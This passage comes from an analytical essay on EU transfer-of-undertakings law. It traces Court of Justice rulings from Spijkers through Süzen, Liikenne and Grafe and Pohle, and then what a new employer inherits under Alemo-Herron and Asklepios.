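The factors don't all fit that purpose equally well. In *Fall River*, the US Supreme Court gave most weight to how workers would see their jobs, but a slaughterman may never notice whether the goodwill has passed. Garde quotes the labor lawyer Davies's example of refuse collectors who empty the same dustbins for a new contractor. If the contractor uses refuse vehicles it already owned, this counts against a transfer, although the work is the same. One defence of including such facts is that the directive burdens the buyer, and a buyer that received only an empty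 building has less reason to bear that burden. In *Burns*, Justice Rehnquist made a similar argument about assets.

It is also unclear how much a buyer can reorganise an entity before it loses its identity. Thüsing and Horler write that the entity loses its identity if the buyer sets up a new work structure, even if the activity stays the same. But they also cite a later case, *Klarenberg*, as showing that an entity can keep its identity after the buyer has completely dissolved it as an organisational unit.

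### The trouble with an unweighted list

The Court told national judges which facts to consider but not how much weight to give each, so two judges could agree on every fact in the table and still disagree about the result. Garde, who borrows the phrase "shopping list approach" for this method, argues that it left national courts uncertain and led them to refer more and more cases with detailed questions of fact. By 2002, the Court of Justice had given 34 judgments on the directive, and the meaning of a transfer was the most litigated question. The EU legislature wrote the identity test into the directive in 1998, but Garde thinks this clarified little, noting that several national courts refused to withdraw their pending questions when the Court invited them to.

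The number of judgments is fairly weak evidence, since easy cases rarely reach the Court of Justice and some of the 34 concerned other parts of the directive. A Dutch catering case is stronger evidence. In 2001, the Hoge Raad decided without consulting the Court of Justice that a change of catering contractor was not a transfer. The Hoge Raad had itself referred *Spijkers* and had known the factors for almost fifteen years. Heerma van Voss writes that it thought it was applying the European case law properly, but that a 2003 ruling by the Court of Justice showed its decision was probably wrong.

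This uncertainty harms both workers and buyers. Spijkers had asked for work within two days, and nearly four years later he was still arguing over whether there had been a transfer. A buyer has to set a price without knowing whether it is taking on a workforce.

The argument for the list is that a simpler rule, based on one fact, would fail in businesses where that fact matters little. If physical assets decided the question, cleaners would have no protection when an office tower changed contractors. If customers decided it, a buyer could take over a slaughterhouse with nearly all its staff and avoid the directive by bringing its own customers. Slynn wrote that "technical rules are to be avoided" and warned that a sale of assets might be a disguise for escaping obligations to the workers. An exact rule would make it easier to design such a sale.

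Courts can also work with the list. In *Gefco v Oates* (2005), a British appeal tribunal approved the way a lower tribunal had applied the factors to find a transfer. National practice can also supply firmer guidelines. In Austria, according to Eurofound, one of the usual signs of a transfer is that more than 10 percent of the employees move to the new employer. That is easy to check, but it is far below a majority, and a directive meant to bring national laws closer together would achieve less if every country chose its own percentage.

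In many sales, the weights make no difference because every factor suggests the same result. If the pump plant's buyer takes the building, machines, patents, order book and all hundred workers and reopens on Monday, they all suggest a transfer. The objection is much more persuasive when the factors conflict, as they did at the slaughterhouse, because the result then depends on weights that the Court did not provide in 1986.

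## From Süzen to Grafe and Pohle: whether people or equipment carry the identity

The *Spijkers* factors suit a slaughterhouse, but a cleaning contract may change hands without any building or machine to trace. The Court of Justice had to decide whether a group of workers could by itself constitute the business, and later whether it still could when the work also required a fleet of buses.

### One cleaner at a savings bank

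Christel Schmidt cleaned the Wacken branch of a savings bank in northern Germany. In February 1992, the bank dismissed her because it was refurbishing the branch and wanted to give the cleaning to Spiegelblank, a firm that already cleaned most of the bank's other premises. Spiegelblank offered her a job at a higher monthly wage. She refused because she calculated that she would have more floor to clean and earn less per hour.

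She challenged the dismissal, and a German appeal court asked the European Court of Justice whether the cleaning could count as part of the bank's business when only one employee did it. The German and British governments argued that it could not, since Spiegelblank had received no economic unit, premises or equipment. In *Christel Schmidt v Spar- und Leihkasse der früheren Ämter Bordesholm* (1994), the European judges rejected these objections. They reasoned that the directive protects all staff, even when only one employee is affected, and that the lack of transferred equipment could not decide the case because *Spijkers* had treated equipment as one factor among several. They noted that the cleaning was similar before and after, as the job offer to Schmidt confirmed, and held that this similarity was typical of a transfer.

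The judges' reasoning about the equipment was sound, but it doesn't follow that similar work is enough to establish a transfer. Garde finds it surprising that the Court gave one factor such priority after saying in *Spijkers* that none was decisive. If similar work is enough, almost every change of contractor is a transfer, and a firm that wins a customer from a rival has to take on the rival's staff. Critics in France and Germany thought this too heavy a burden on employers. In 1995, France's Cour de cassation refused to follow the ruling.

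### The retreat in Süzen

Three years later, the Court changed course. According to Eurofound's *European Court of Justice U-turn on transfers brings uncertainty for employees* (1997), Ayse Süzen cleaned a school in Germany and lost her job when her employer lost the cleaning contract. *Suzen v Zehnacker Gebaudereinigung GmbH Krankenhausservice*, a note by the British trade union law firm Thompsons, adds that eight cleaners had worked on the contract. The new contractor did not re-employ the dismissed cleaners.

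On March 11, 1997, the Court held that a change of contractor is not a transfer if neither significant assets nor a major part of the workforce moves to the new firm. Ireland's Employment Appeals Tribunal later restated this as a rule that losing a service contract to a competitor cannot by itself show a transfer. On this view, the old contractor has lost a customer in the ordinary course of business.

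The ruling still allowed cleaners to be protected. The European Court of Justice's *Oy Liikenne Ab v Pekka Liskojärvi and Pentti Juntunen* (2001) restates the reasoning. Some businesses can run without significant assets, so their identity can't depend on whether assets move. Where an activity is labour-intensive, a group of workers permanently engaged in a joint task may itself be an economic entity. The entity keeps its identity if the new employer continues the activity and takes on "a major part, in terms of their numbers and skills" of the workers the old employer had assigned to the task.

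A week after *Süzen*, the President of the European Court of Justice suspended several other cleaning cases, according to the judgment that later decided them, *Hernández Vidal* (1998). Garde explains that by then the Court had split the inquiry into two questions. A judge first asks whether there was an economic entity, which requires a group with some structure and autonomy, and only then whether that entity passed to the new employer. A contractor that sends whoever is free to whichever building needs cleaning may have no such group, so there would be nothing to transfer even if the next contractor hired half its staff.

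In the later case of *Jouini* (2007), reproduced in legalguide.ie's *Transfer Cases*, an office worker, a branch manager, some customer advisers and a third of the temporary workers moved from one employment agency to another that served the same clients. The Court said such a group could be an economic entity if it could provide the service without other significant assets or other parts of the old agency. A minority of the old firm's workforce can therefore be enough when it forms a working part of the business.

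The two contractors don't have to deal with each other either. In *Temco* (2002), Volkswagen had a cleaning contract with one firm, which passed the work to its subsidiary. Volkswagen then gave the contract to Temco, which took on some of the subsidiary's cleaners. The subsidiary had never had a contract with Volkswagen, but Garde reports that the Court thought indirect contractual links were enough.

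Garde thinks the Court implicitly overruled *Schmidt*, because the 1998 judgments don't mention it, but acknowledges that others disagree. The part about similar work seems to be gone. The part about equipment is still in use. Advocate General Sharpston (2019) relied on it in *Grafe and Pohle* for the point that a transfer can happen without any tangible assets.

Not all contractors gained from the new rule. In Britain, where the Court of Appeal followed *Süzen* within about two weeks, contractors had become used to bidding on the assumption that they would inherit the staff, and a firm that lost a contract could expect its workers to move to the new contractor. After *Süzen*, Eurofound reports, the losing firm might have to keep them or pay for their dismissal, and employers' associations feared that this could force many companies into liquidation. The *Financial Times* suggested that clients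 might now be able to choose whether to invite bids that included the existing staff's rights. Thompsons thought the press had greatly exaggerated the ruling's effect, although it would have preferred no such ruling.

### Hiring the staff because you hired the staff

The *Süzen* test is circular because whether a new contractor must take on the old staff depends on whether it has already chosen to take on most of them.

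Suppose 20 people clean an office tower and the firm that wins the contract needs 20. In the table, the firm fills any places not taken by the old cleaners with its own. If there is a transfer, the contracts of all 20 old cleaners pass to the firm, including those of the people it turned down.

| Old cleaners it chooses to hire | Is there a transfer? | Old contracts that pass | People for 20 jobs |
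|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 18 | Very probably | 20 | 22 |
| 12 | Arguably | 20, if so | 28, if so |
| 3 | No | 0 | 20 |

The firm in the middle row has the strongest reason to change its plans. It would like to keep 12 of the old cleaners, but it might then have to take all 20 on their old terms, eight more than it wants. It can remove that risk by keeping only three, but then nine cleaners lose jobs they would have had without the directive. Garde calls this paradoxical, because a rule meant to protect workers gives the new employer a good reason not to employ them. It is unclear how often contractors act on that reason, since a firm that has to start on Monday may badly need people who know the building.

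The directive also prohibits dismissals made solely because of the transfer, but this cannot resolve the circularity because the prohibition applies only if there has been a transfer. The American duty to bargain has a similar weakness because it also depends on whom the new employer hires.

The Court's reasoning partly answers this. In a labour-intensive business, the workers are what the European Court of Justice calls an "organised body of assets", so a firm that hires most of them gains something valuable that its predecessor built, while a firm that hires none gains only the chance to do the work, which it won in competition. In *Liikenne*, the Court added that bidders have to work out for themselves whether taking over staff would be worthwhile and whether it would amount to a transfer. It considered this uncertainty a normal part of competing for contracts.

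This explains fairly well why the first firm should owe more than the second. But it doesn't protect the workers the new firm rejects, who need protection most.

### Asking why the contractor didn't hire

English judges tried to resolve this circularity by looking at the contractor's motive. In *ECM* (1999), which Garde discusses, the Court of Appeal held that a tribunal could consider why a contractor had refused to take on the old staff. It went further in *ADI v Willer* (2001), a case about security guards, holding that if the contractor's main reason for refusing was to avoid the directive, the tribunal had to treat the guards as if the contractor had taken them on.

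Lord Justice Simon Brown dissented because he could not reconcile this with the Court of Justice's rulings. His objection is a good one, because the two-question approach requires that the entity both exist and pass to the new employer, whereas under the English rule a court can find a transfer even when hardly any employees have moved. On the other side, Garde points out that the directive is mandatory and that employers shouldn't be able to opt out of it by how they arrange their hiring. She hoped a national court would refer the question to the Court of Justice.

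It is also hard to tell whether a firm's motive is to avoid the directive or just to control its costs. A firm might reject the tower's cleaners because its own people cost less, and they may cost less because the firm doesn't owe them the old terms.

### The British rule on changes of service provider

In 2006, Britain dealt with the problem by adding a second kind of transfer to its TUPE regulations, one that does not require a business to pass from one employer to another. As *McCarrick v Hunter* explains, this rule has no equivalent in the directive. It applies when a client contracts out a service, moves it from one provider to another, or takes it back in-house. The employees assigned to the service then become employees of whoever provides it next, which may be the client.

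The rule has three main conditions:

1. Immediately before the change, there must be an organised group of employees in Great Britain whose principal purpose is to carry out the activities for that client.
2. The client must intend the new provider to carry on the activities, and not just for a single event or a short-term task.
3. The activities must not consist wholly or mainly of supplying goods for the client's use.

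None of these conditions depends on whom the new contractor hires. At the office tower, all 20 cleaners would move to the new firm whether it wanted 18 of them or three, so it would gain nothing by turning them away. The losing firm would know that its staff would leave with the contract, a certainty contractors had feared losing in 1997.

The drawback is that the rule comes close to the result in *Schmidt*, and a firm with a better way of cleaning the tower has to start with its rival's workforce on its rival's terms of employment. Some cases would also still be disputed, since a cleaner who spends one day a week in each of five buildings might not belong to a group organised for any of the five clients. But the dispute would be about how the old employer organised its work, which the new contractor can't change after winning the bid.

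### Thirty-three drivers and no buses

Many services need both people and equipment. The *Liikenne* case began when a public board in the Helsinki area put seven local bus routes out to tender and awarded them to a new operator, Liikenne, for three years. The old operator had run the routes with 26 buses, and it dismissed 45 drivers. Liikenne hired all 33 who applied, along with 18 others, and put the 33 on the industry's general collective agreement, whose terms were worse overall than their old ones. It ordered 22 new buses. It took almost nothing from the old operator except two buses, which it leased for two or three months, and some of the drivers' uniforms.

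Two of the drivers sued for their old terms and won in two Finnish courts. At the European Court of Justice, the European Commission argued that hiring an essential part of the staff was decisive, as it had been for cleaners. The Court disagreed because bus transport requires substantial plant and equipment. It held that where tangible assets contribute significantly to an activity, the failure to transfer them "must lead to the conclusion that the entity does not retain its identity". The drivers therefore had no claim to their old terms under the directive.

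The contract with Liikenne was worth money to the board, and the drivers' lawyer argued that it was an important intangible asset that had passed between the operators. The Court replied that the old contract normally loses all its value when it expires, because everyone can then bid again.

Garde concludes that the Court had ranked the two tests, so that taking on the workforce matters only if the business can function without assets. In an asset-based activity, one that depends on equipment, the failure to transfer the equipment is enough to exclude the directive. She sees an advantage in this, because judges in such cases no longer have to ask why an employer refused to take the staff.

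The ruling is still hard to reconcile with *Spijkers*. Nearly three-quarters of the drivers had moved, and the new operator was running the same routes. The Court also said that captive customers count as transferred, which may well describe people who depend on one bus route. It let a single missing factor outweigh all of this, although it repeated in the same judgment that judges must not consider any factor in isolation.

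### When the client owns the equipment

Equipment can pass to a new contractor without the old one selling it. In *Allen* (1999), two companies in the same group dug tunnels at a British coal mine. One subcontracted work to the other, which had lower labor costs. Tunnelling needs a lot of machinery, and the first company transferred none to the second. But mine owners commonly supply the machinery, and the second company could use the machines the owner had previously provided to the first. According to the extracts in legalguide.ie's collection, the Court therefore thought the lack of a transfer of assets between the companies was not decisive.

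Hospital catering raises the same issue. After the *Liikenne* ruling, the British trade magazine Commercial Motor warned transport operators not to celebrate yet, citing a dispute over Sodexho's takeover of a hospital catering contract from Sanrest. That dispute led to *Abler* (2003), which persuaded Heerma van Voss that the Hoge Raad had probably been wrong to find no transfer when a Dutch catering contract changed hands. The reasoning in *Allen* applies easily because a kitchen normally stays in the hospital when the caterer changes.

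This matters more for the cooks than it did for the tunnellers, because the second company had hired the tunnellers. According to Sharpston's summary of the later case law, an entity whose activity is based essentially on manpower can't keep its identity unless the new operator hires a majority of the old staff. If the activity is based essentially on equipment, there can be a transfer even when the new operator hires none of them. A caterer that takes over the kitchen therefore can't avoid the directive by declining to hire the cooks, although a cleaning firm can avoid it by not hiring the old cleaners.

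The outcome therefore depends heavily on the classification. A hospital might hire one contractor to cook and another to clean the wards. If both lose their contracts to firms that bring their own people, the cooks may have a right to stay while the cleaners don't, though neither group would see much reason for the difference.

*Colino Sigüenza* (2018) applied similar reasoning to a municipal music school in Spain. The contractor that ran the school stopped operating it before the end of the school year and dismissed its staff. The town then gave the same premises and instruments to a new contractor for the following year. The Court held that the five-month closure, which included the summer holiday, did not rule out a transfer.

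### Breaking up the business after buying it

An employer that takes over people and equipment does not necessarily destroy the entity's identity by reorganising it. In *Klarenberg* (2009), the new employer had moved the workers it took over into its own departments, and argued that the old unit no longer existed. The Court held that the part of the business did not have to remain organisationally independent, but the functional link between its elements had to survive, so that the new employer could still use them together for the same or a similar activity.

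Suppose the pump plant's buyer abolishes the machining department and spreads the machinists among its own teams. There can still be a transfer if they use the same lathes to make parts for the same pumps, but the link is gone if the buyer sells the lathes and has the machinists drive delivery vans. The ruling prevents a buyer from escaping the directive just by reorganising the staff, but judges must decide how much of the link has to remain.

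### The buses that nobody could use

*Grafe and Pohle* also concerned a bus service. Südbrandenburger Nahverkehrs (SBN) had run the public buses in Oberspreewald-Lausitz, a rural district in eastern Germany, since August 2008. When the district invited new bids in September 2016, SBN decided it couldn't make a viable offer, so it closed down and dismissed its employees. The new operator, OSL Bus, began on August 1, 2017, the day after SBN stopped. Sharpston reports that OSL Bus hired 85 percent of SBN's staff, but it declined to buy or lease any buses, depots or workshops.

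Reiner Grafe had driven for SBN or its predecessor since 1978. OSL Bus hired him but put him on the starting grade, and he wanted it to count his earlier service. OSL Bus did not hire Jürgen Pohle, who had worked for SBN or its predecessor since 1979. He challenged his dismissal, and claimed €68,034.56 in severance from SBN if the challenge failed. SBN replied that it owed him nothing because his employment contract had passed to OSL Bus. A firm that has lost a contract often has reason to argue for a transfer, as SBN did here.

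OSL Bus relied on the *Liikenne* ruling, which seemed to decide the case, but SBN's buses were of little use to the winner of the new contract. They were 13 years old on average, and the district's ten-year contract allowed a maximum of 15. They met the Euro 3 or Euro 4 emissions standards, while the district required Euro 6, and none met its rules on access for disabled passengers.

Sharpston thought these facts made the two cases crucially different. The *Liikenne* ruling was about assets "necessary for the proper functioning of the entity", but SBN's buses would have gone to the scrapyard. The Helsinki operator seems to have left the old buses behind for commercial reasons, since it already had nearly enough of its own. She proposed that where legal, technical or environmental constraints make taking over the old assets unviable, the national court should disregard what happened to them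 and assess everything else.

In *Grafe and Pohle* (2020), the European Court of Justice reached much the same result in more cautious terms. The Court noted that in 2001 it had called the failure to transfer buses "a circumstance to be taken into account", so it had not made this the sole test for every bus company. Here, external constraints had dictated the new operator's decision not to take over the buses. The Court also observed that SBN would soon have had to replace its fleet if it had bid and won.

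That observation is probably the best argument in the judgment. If the company would have replaced its buses anyway and remained the same company, new buses on the day of the changeover are weak evidence of whether the business has kept its identity.

The Court also noted that the service was essentially similar and had continued without a break, probably on many of the same routes and for many of the same passengers. Experienced drivers were scarce in the district, and they had to know the routes, timetables, fares and rail connections well enough to sell tickets and advise passengers. Most of the drivers had moved to OSL Bus and were doing the same or similar work. The Court said these facts could support a finding that a transfer had occurred, but left that decision to the German labor court.

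The Commission had taken the opposite view, arguing that a bus service does not become labour-intensive because the old operator's buses are worn out. The argument has some merit, since OSL Bus needed a fleet just as much as Liikenne did. The Court accepted that bus transport required substantial equipment and did not reclassify it as labour-intensive, but it still allowed the hiring of the drivers to count towards a transfer.

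The two bus rulings are harder to reconcile than the Court suggests. In 2001, the Court also wrote that the missing buses "must" lead to the conclusion that the entity had lost its identity, and in the new judgment it quotes that passage without really explaining why the same conclusion does not follow. The drivers in Helsinki and in Oberspreewald-Lausitz were in much the same position, with new buses on familiar routes and worse terms than before. The cases differed mainly in why the new operator had not wanted the old vehicles, which had nothing to do with the drivers.

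The reliance on external constraints also leaves a gap. Sharpston warned that if missing assets were decisive, a new operator could easily escape the directive by declining to take them, and wrote that this "clearly cannot be right". But the ruling itself protects drivers only where the new operator had no sensible choice but to replace the buses, so it does not cover an operator that could use the old buses and buys new ones to escape the directive. A national judge still has some room to find a transfer in that case, because the Court said that buses are not the sole test.

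## What the new employer takes over under the directive, and how far it is bound

Reiner Grafe, the bus driver, wanted the new operator, OSL Bus, to count his earlier service. A finding that the business had kept its identity would have helped him only if it gave him a claim against OSL Bus. Articles 3 to 6 of the Acquired Rights Directive set out what a new employer takes over after a transfer, and they leave out some things a worker might expect to keep.

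### The contract passes automatically

Article 3(1) gives the new employer the old employer's rights and obligations under every employment contract that exists on the date of the transfer. The pump plant's buyer would owe the machinists the pay and hours in their contracts, along with any wages the seller had left unpaid. Unlike in *Golden State*, the buyer's liability doesn't depend on what it knew. Article 3(2) lets countries require the seller to tell the buyer what it is taking on, but the workers keep their claims even if the seller says nothing.

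The seller is normally no longer liable to the workers after the transfer. This is bad for a worker whose old employer has more money than the new one, so member states may keep the seller liable alongside the buyer for obligations that arose before the transfer. Germany does so for obligations that fall due within a year of the transfer. The reason, according to Thüsing and Horler, is that the seller has been paid for a business that the workforce helped to build.

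The parties can't choose when employment contracts transfer to the new employer. In September 1990, a private body called Newtec took over a British government training office in Wales, and the government lent it 43 civil servants for three years. Eighteen of them then resigned from the civil service and joined Newtec, which later became part of Celtec. One of the eighteen, Ms Hawkes, had been a civil servant since 1985. British redundancy pay depends on continuous service, and when Celtec dismissed her in 1998, it refused to count her years in government. A British appeal tribunal agreed with Celtec because the transfer was complete long before she became Newtec's employee.

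In *Celtec* (2005), the Court of Justice held that a transfer has a single date, on which responsibility as employer for running the business moves to the new employer. The contracts pass on that date whatever the parties have agreed, since employers could otherwise suspend the workers' protection for as long as they liked. Taken literally, this means that Hawkes's contract could have passed to Newtec in 1990, when everyone still treated her as a civil servant on loan. The directive protects people who work in the business on the transfer date, but not those who have already left or those hired later.

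### Refusing to move

Neither employer can stop a worker's contract from passing to the new employer, and the transfer does not require her consent. She can still refuse to go, because forcing her to work for an employer she had not chosen would be at odds with protecting her. In *Katsikas and others v Konstantinidis and others* (1992), the Court of Justice held that the directive does not prevent a worker from objecting to the transfer of her contract.

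But the directive does not guarantee that a worker who objects to the transfer can keep her old job. In *Berg and Busschers v Besselsen* (1988), the Court explained that the directive aims to let workers continue with the new employer on the same terms, not to keep them with the old employer if they dislike the new one. National law therefore decides what happens to a worker who objects. Germany gives her a right to stay with the old employer, which the directive does not require.

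She has to know about the transfer in advance to make that choice sensibly. Article 7 requires the employers to inform the workers' representatives. The employers have to inform the workers themselves only if the workers have no representatives through no fault of their own. German law requires employers to notify the workers in every case.

### Agreeing to worse terms

A worker who does move might accept worse terms to please the new employer. In *Foreningen Af Arbejdsledere I Danmark v Daddy's Dance Hall A/S* (1988), Mr Tellerup managed a restaurant for a Danish company, Irma Catering, which lost its lease and dismissed all its staff. His notice ran until the end of April 1983, but the new leaseholder, Daddy's Dance Hall, took over on February 25 and immediately rehired everyone. Tellerup's new contract replaced his commission with a fixed salary and set a three-month trial period, during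 which either side could end the contract with 14 days' notice.

The Court of Justice held that workers cannot waive the directive's protection. Brightmine's *Transfer of undertakings* summarizes the ruling as letting a worker and a new employer agree to changes after a transfer only if national law would have allowed the same changes without a transfer. The pump plant's buyer therefore can't offer the machinists $24 an hour on opening day and treat their signatures as consent. In *Burns*, the new employer was free to do almost exactly that. Under the directive, the buyer can still propose a pay cut later, as the seller could have done, but the transfer can't be the reason.

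The reason for a change can be hard to establish. A buyer that waits a year and then cites falling orders may be telling the truth, or it may have planned the cut before it bought the plant.

### Dismissals after a transfer

Under Article 4(1), a transfer is not in itself a ground for dismissal by either the old employer or the new one. The article allows dismissals for "economic, technical or organisational reasons entailing changes in the workforce". If the pump plant's buyer already has a payroll department, it may not need a second one, and it could probably dismiss some of the clerks. It would have much more trouble justifying dismissing the machinists and then rehiring them at $24, because it would still need the same people for the same jobs. Thüsing and Horler write that the transfer must not be the prevailing reason for a dismissal, and that the directive is typically violated if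 workers lose their jobs around the time of the transfer and the new employer then rehires them.

If a contract ends because the transfer substantially worsened the worker's conditions, Article 4(2) treats the employer as responsible for the termination, even if the worker resigned. The directive does not set the compensation, so what the worker receives depends on national dismissal law.

### One worker, two new employers

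Sonia Govaerts had worked for the cleaning company ISS and its predecessors since 1992. In April 2013, she became project manager for its work in the Belgian city of Ghent, which had divided its buildings into three lots. ISS lost the contracts for all three that summer. Atalian won two lots (the museums and historical buildings, and the administrative buildings), and Cleaning Masters won the libraries and community centers. ISS told Govaerts that she now worked for Atalian, but Atalian denied that it had any contract with her.

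She sued both companies. The first court ordered ISS to pay her compensation, reasoning that she had managed the cleaning without doing any of it and so was not part of the transferred business. On appeal, ISS argued that 85 percent of her contract had gone to Atalian and 15 percent to Cleaning Masters. The appeal court thought she had belonged to the transferred business, and asked the Court of Justice what should happen to her contract.

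In *ISS Facility Services* (2020), the Court of Justice preferred to divide a worker's contract between the companies that took over her work, in proportion to what she did for each. The national court could measure this by the value of the lots each company took over or by the hours she spent on them. The Court rejected the possibility that her contract passed to nobody, because that would defeat the directive's purpose. Transferring the whole contract to Atalian, one of the new employers, would have protected her, but Atalian would then have owed full-time pay for a part-time job.

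ISS's proposed split would give Govaerts 34 hours of a 40-hour week with Atalian and six with Cleaning Masters. That preserves her total pay, but she would be a project manager for two competing firms, which may both need her at the same time. The Court allowed a division only if it is feasible and does not worsen her conditions or reduce her rights. If the contract ends because the division fails that test, the new employers are responsible for the termination, even if she resigns.

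This exception may apply more often than the rule. DAC Beachcroft, a British law firm, expects that splitting a contract will usually harm the worker, and that the new employers may then owe notice pay, compensation for unfair dismissal and perhaps redundancy pay. Another firm, Lewis Silkin, points out in *Employment contract of transferring worker can be split between transferees* that a company could inherit only a couple of hours of someone's week. The ruling therefore gives a worker like Govaerts a good claim to payment but rather weak protection against losing her job.

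### Collective terms, pensions and representatives

Article 3(3) requires the new employer to keep observing the terms of a collective agreement until the agreement ends or another one takes effect, although a country may limit this period to as little as one year. The pump plant's agreement has two years left, so the $31 wage could last two years in one country and one year in another.

In Germany, according to Thüsing and Horler, a collective agreement can continue to apply directly under the general rules. Otherwise, its terms become part of each worker's contract, fixed as they stood on the day of the transfer, and the employer can't change them to the worker's disadvantage for a year. There are exceptions, such as when the new employer has a different collective agreement that covers the same matters. Britain did not adopt the one-year limit when it first put the directive into national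 law.

Company pensions are the largest gap in the directive's protection. Under Article 3(4), rights to old-age, invalidity and survivors' benefits from an employer's supplementary scheme do not pass to the new employer unless national law provides for it. Countries must protect the old-age and survivors' benefits that current and former workers have already built up, but a machinist could keep her $31 an hour and stop earning further pension benefits.

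If the business remains autonomous after the transfer, Article 6 lets the workers' representatives keep their status and functions on the same terms, unless the conditions for appointing new ones are already met. If the buyer absorbs the plant into its own organization, the country has to make sure the workers are properly represented until they can choose new representatives. Germany does this by giving a temporary mandate to the old works council, the body that employees elect to deal with management. An American union keeps its position if enough of its members are in the new workforce, whereas the test under Article 6 is whether the business still runs as a separate unit.

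### Werhof and the pay rise after the sale

Many European employment contracts set pay by referring to a collective agreement that others negotiate, rather than by stating a wage. A static clause refers to one particular agreement, while a dynamic clause also covers any agreement that replaces it. After a transfer, a dynamic clause could require the new employer to grant pay rises that it had no part in negotiating.

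In *Werhof* (2006), a German worker's contract referred to the agreements between the metalworkers' union and a regional employers' federation. His original employer belonged to the federation, but the company that took over the business did not. He claimed rights under an agreement made after the transfer. The Court of Justice ruled that the directive allowed German law to freeze his terms at the date of the transfer.

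The European Court of Justice had two reasons, according to the UK Supreme Court's judgment in *Parkwood Leisure Limited v Alemo-Herron and others* (2011). The directive was meant to preserve the rights workers had on the day of the transfer, not their hopes of a future pay rise. Tying the new employer to every later agreement might also interfere with its right not to join the federation. The European Court was more cautious than its Advocate General, who had relied on the principle that a contract can't impose obligations on third parties. Applied consistently, that principle would defeat the directive, which exists to make a new employer honor contracts it never signed.

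The ruling established that a country may freeze the terms. It did not settle whether a country must.

### Alemo-Herron: a pay bargain without a seat

Alemo-Herron and his colleagues worked in the leisure department of Lewisham council in London. Their contracts entitled them to terms "negotiated from time to time" by the National Joint Council for Local Government Services (NJC), on which local authority employers and unions sit. In 2002, the council contracted the department out to a private company, CCL, which paid the agreed rates until they expired in March 2004. Talks on new rates had just begun when another private company, Parkwood, took over CCL's business in May. The NJC reached a three-year deal on June 4.

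As a private company, Parkwood could not belong to the NJC, so it had no say in the deal. It first refused to pay the increases for 2004 and 2005, then paid them in a settlement without admitting that it owed them. When it also refused to pay the increases for 2006 and 2007, the workers sued. They lost in the employment tribunal, won on appeal, and lost again in the Court of Appeal.

Lord Hope, writing for the UK Supreme Court, thought that English contract law alone would clearly bind Parkwood to wages set in talks it had no part in. Two parties are free to agree that a third will set the wage, and Parkwood had inherited a contract that did this. He also pointed out that Article 8 (Article 7 in the 1977 text) allows countries to treat workers better than the directive requires. The Court of Justice had not decided in *Werhof* whether EU law prohibited this more generous approach, so the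 Supreme Court referred the question to it.

The Court's Advocate General thought that the directive did not prohibit this, but on July 18, 2013, the Court held that it did. A country may not enforce a dynamic clause against a new employer for agreements made after the transfer if that employer cannot take part in negotiating them. FRA's *CJEU*, a case summary from the EU's fundamental rights agency, reproduces the ruling.

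*Alemo Herron v Parkwood Leisure CJEU*, by the barrister Jupp (2013), explains that the Court read the directive as seeking a fair balance between workers and the new employer, which must be able to make the changes it needs to carry on its business. The Court expected those changes to be considerable when work moved from the public to the private sector. It also relied on Article 16 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom to conduct a business, including freedom of contract. Parkwood could not defend its interests in the talks that set its workers' pay.

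In practice, the wage stays where it was until the new employer agrees to raise it. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, a frozen wage of $31 is worth about $28.37 after three years. Britain changed its rules in 2014 to match the ruling, according to Lewis Silkin's *TUPE and collective agreements*.

### Whose freedom of contract?

Scholars have criticized the judgment heavily. One of their main objections concerns Article 8, under which the directive sets only a minimum. English law gave workers more, and the Court used a fundamental right against that more generous rule, which turned the minimum into a maximum on this point. Other employers could try the same argument against national consumer or environmental laws that go further than EU law requires.

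The idea of a "fair balance" is also hard to find in the directive's text. Lord Hope had noted that the recitals, which state the directive's purposes, mention protecting employees but not employers. The articles do account for employers' interests, through the one-year limit on collective terms and the permission for some dismissals. But that suggests the legislature had already struck its balance, and it is not obvious why the Court should add to it.

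Freedom of contract also supports the workers, who had freely agreed on the clause with Lewisham. Before taking over the business, Parkwood could have read the clause and offered less. The NJC's talks were already under way, so Parkwood can hardly have been surprised by a pay rise in 2004. It could not have known what the NJC would agree on in ten years' time, but companies often sign contracts with prices they can't predict.

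The Court's best point is that Parkwood could not easily get out of the arrangement. Workers with a guaranteed share in every public-sector pay rise have little reason to give it up, so it would have been hard to renegotiate with them, as critics suggest Parkwood could have done. *Daddy's Dance Hall* also limits the changes a new employer can ask for when the transfer is the reason for them. The worry about an open-ended obligation is therefore reasonable, but it seems to justify letting the employer end the obligation after fair notice more than a rule that the obligation never passes to the new employer.

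Gill-Pedro, in *Freedom to Conduct Business in EU Law*, criticizes the Court's idea of freedom. He distinguishes between freedom as the absence of any interference and freedom as the absence of domination, where domination usually means being at the mercy of someone else's arbitrary power. He argues that Article 16 and the older cases fit the idea of freedom from domination, but that the Court has recently moved toward freedom from interference, with consequences for national democracies. A labor law passed by an elected parliament interferes with a business but does not necessarily dominate it. Parkwood might answer that it was at the mercy of the NJC, where it had no vote, so the distinction does not clearly decide the case against Parkwood.

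### Asklepios: the clause survives in Germany

Four years later, the Court of Justice reached a different result for two German hospital workers. Ivan Felja was a caretaker and gardener at a municipal hospital, and Vittoria Graf was a care assistant there. In 1997, their part of the hospital passed to a private company, KLS FM. KLS FM did not belong to any employers' association that had negotiated a collective agreement, but its contracts with the two workers tied their terms to the public-sector agreement and whatever replaced it. In 2008, their jobs passed to Asklepios, which objected to following the newer agreements.

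In *Asklepios Kliniken Langen-Seligenstadt* (2017), the Court of Justice held that a dynamic clause freely agreed between the old employer and the worker does in principle pass to the new employer, provided national law lets the new employer adjust the terms afterward, both by agreement and unilaterally. The German court had said in its question that German law allows both. Asklepios doubted that these options were real or effective, but the Court of Justice left that to the German judges.

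The judgment describes *Werhof* as a case about a static clause, although the UK Supreme Court had read the same clause as dynamic. This description makes the rulings look more consistent than they are. If *Werhof* was about a static clause, it gives little guidance on whether a dynamic one should pass to the new employer.

Latzel (2017), in *Trotz geschickter Vorlage*, attributes much of the result to how skillfully the German court framed its question. He thinks the Court of Justice merely confirmed its earlier case law and that the position of dynamic clauses remains unclear. Still, the German court could use the answer, and Traber (2018), in *Continued application of church labour law for secular employer*, reports that it later upheld another dynamic clause after a transfer.

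Together, the two rulings seem to mean that later agreements can bind a new employer if it has some effective influence over the terms, either by taking part in the negotiations or by being able to change the terms afterward. This principle is sensible, and it resembles the notice period that would have answered the Court's worry about Parkwood. National courts must still decide how easy it must be to change the terms. The clause is worth little to the worker if the new employer can change them too easily, but an employer that can hardly ever change them is in Parkwood's position.

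### When the old employer is insolvent

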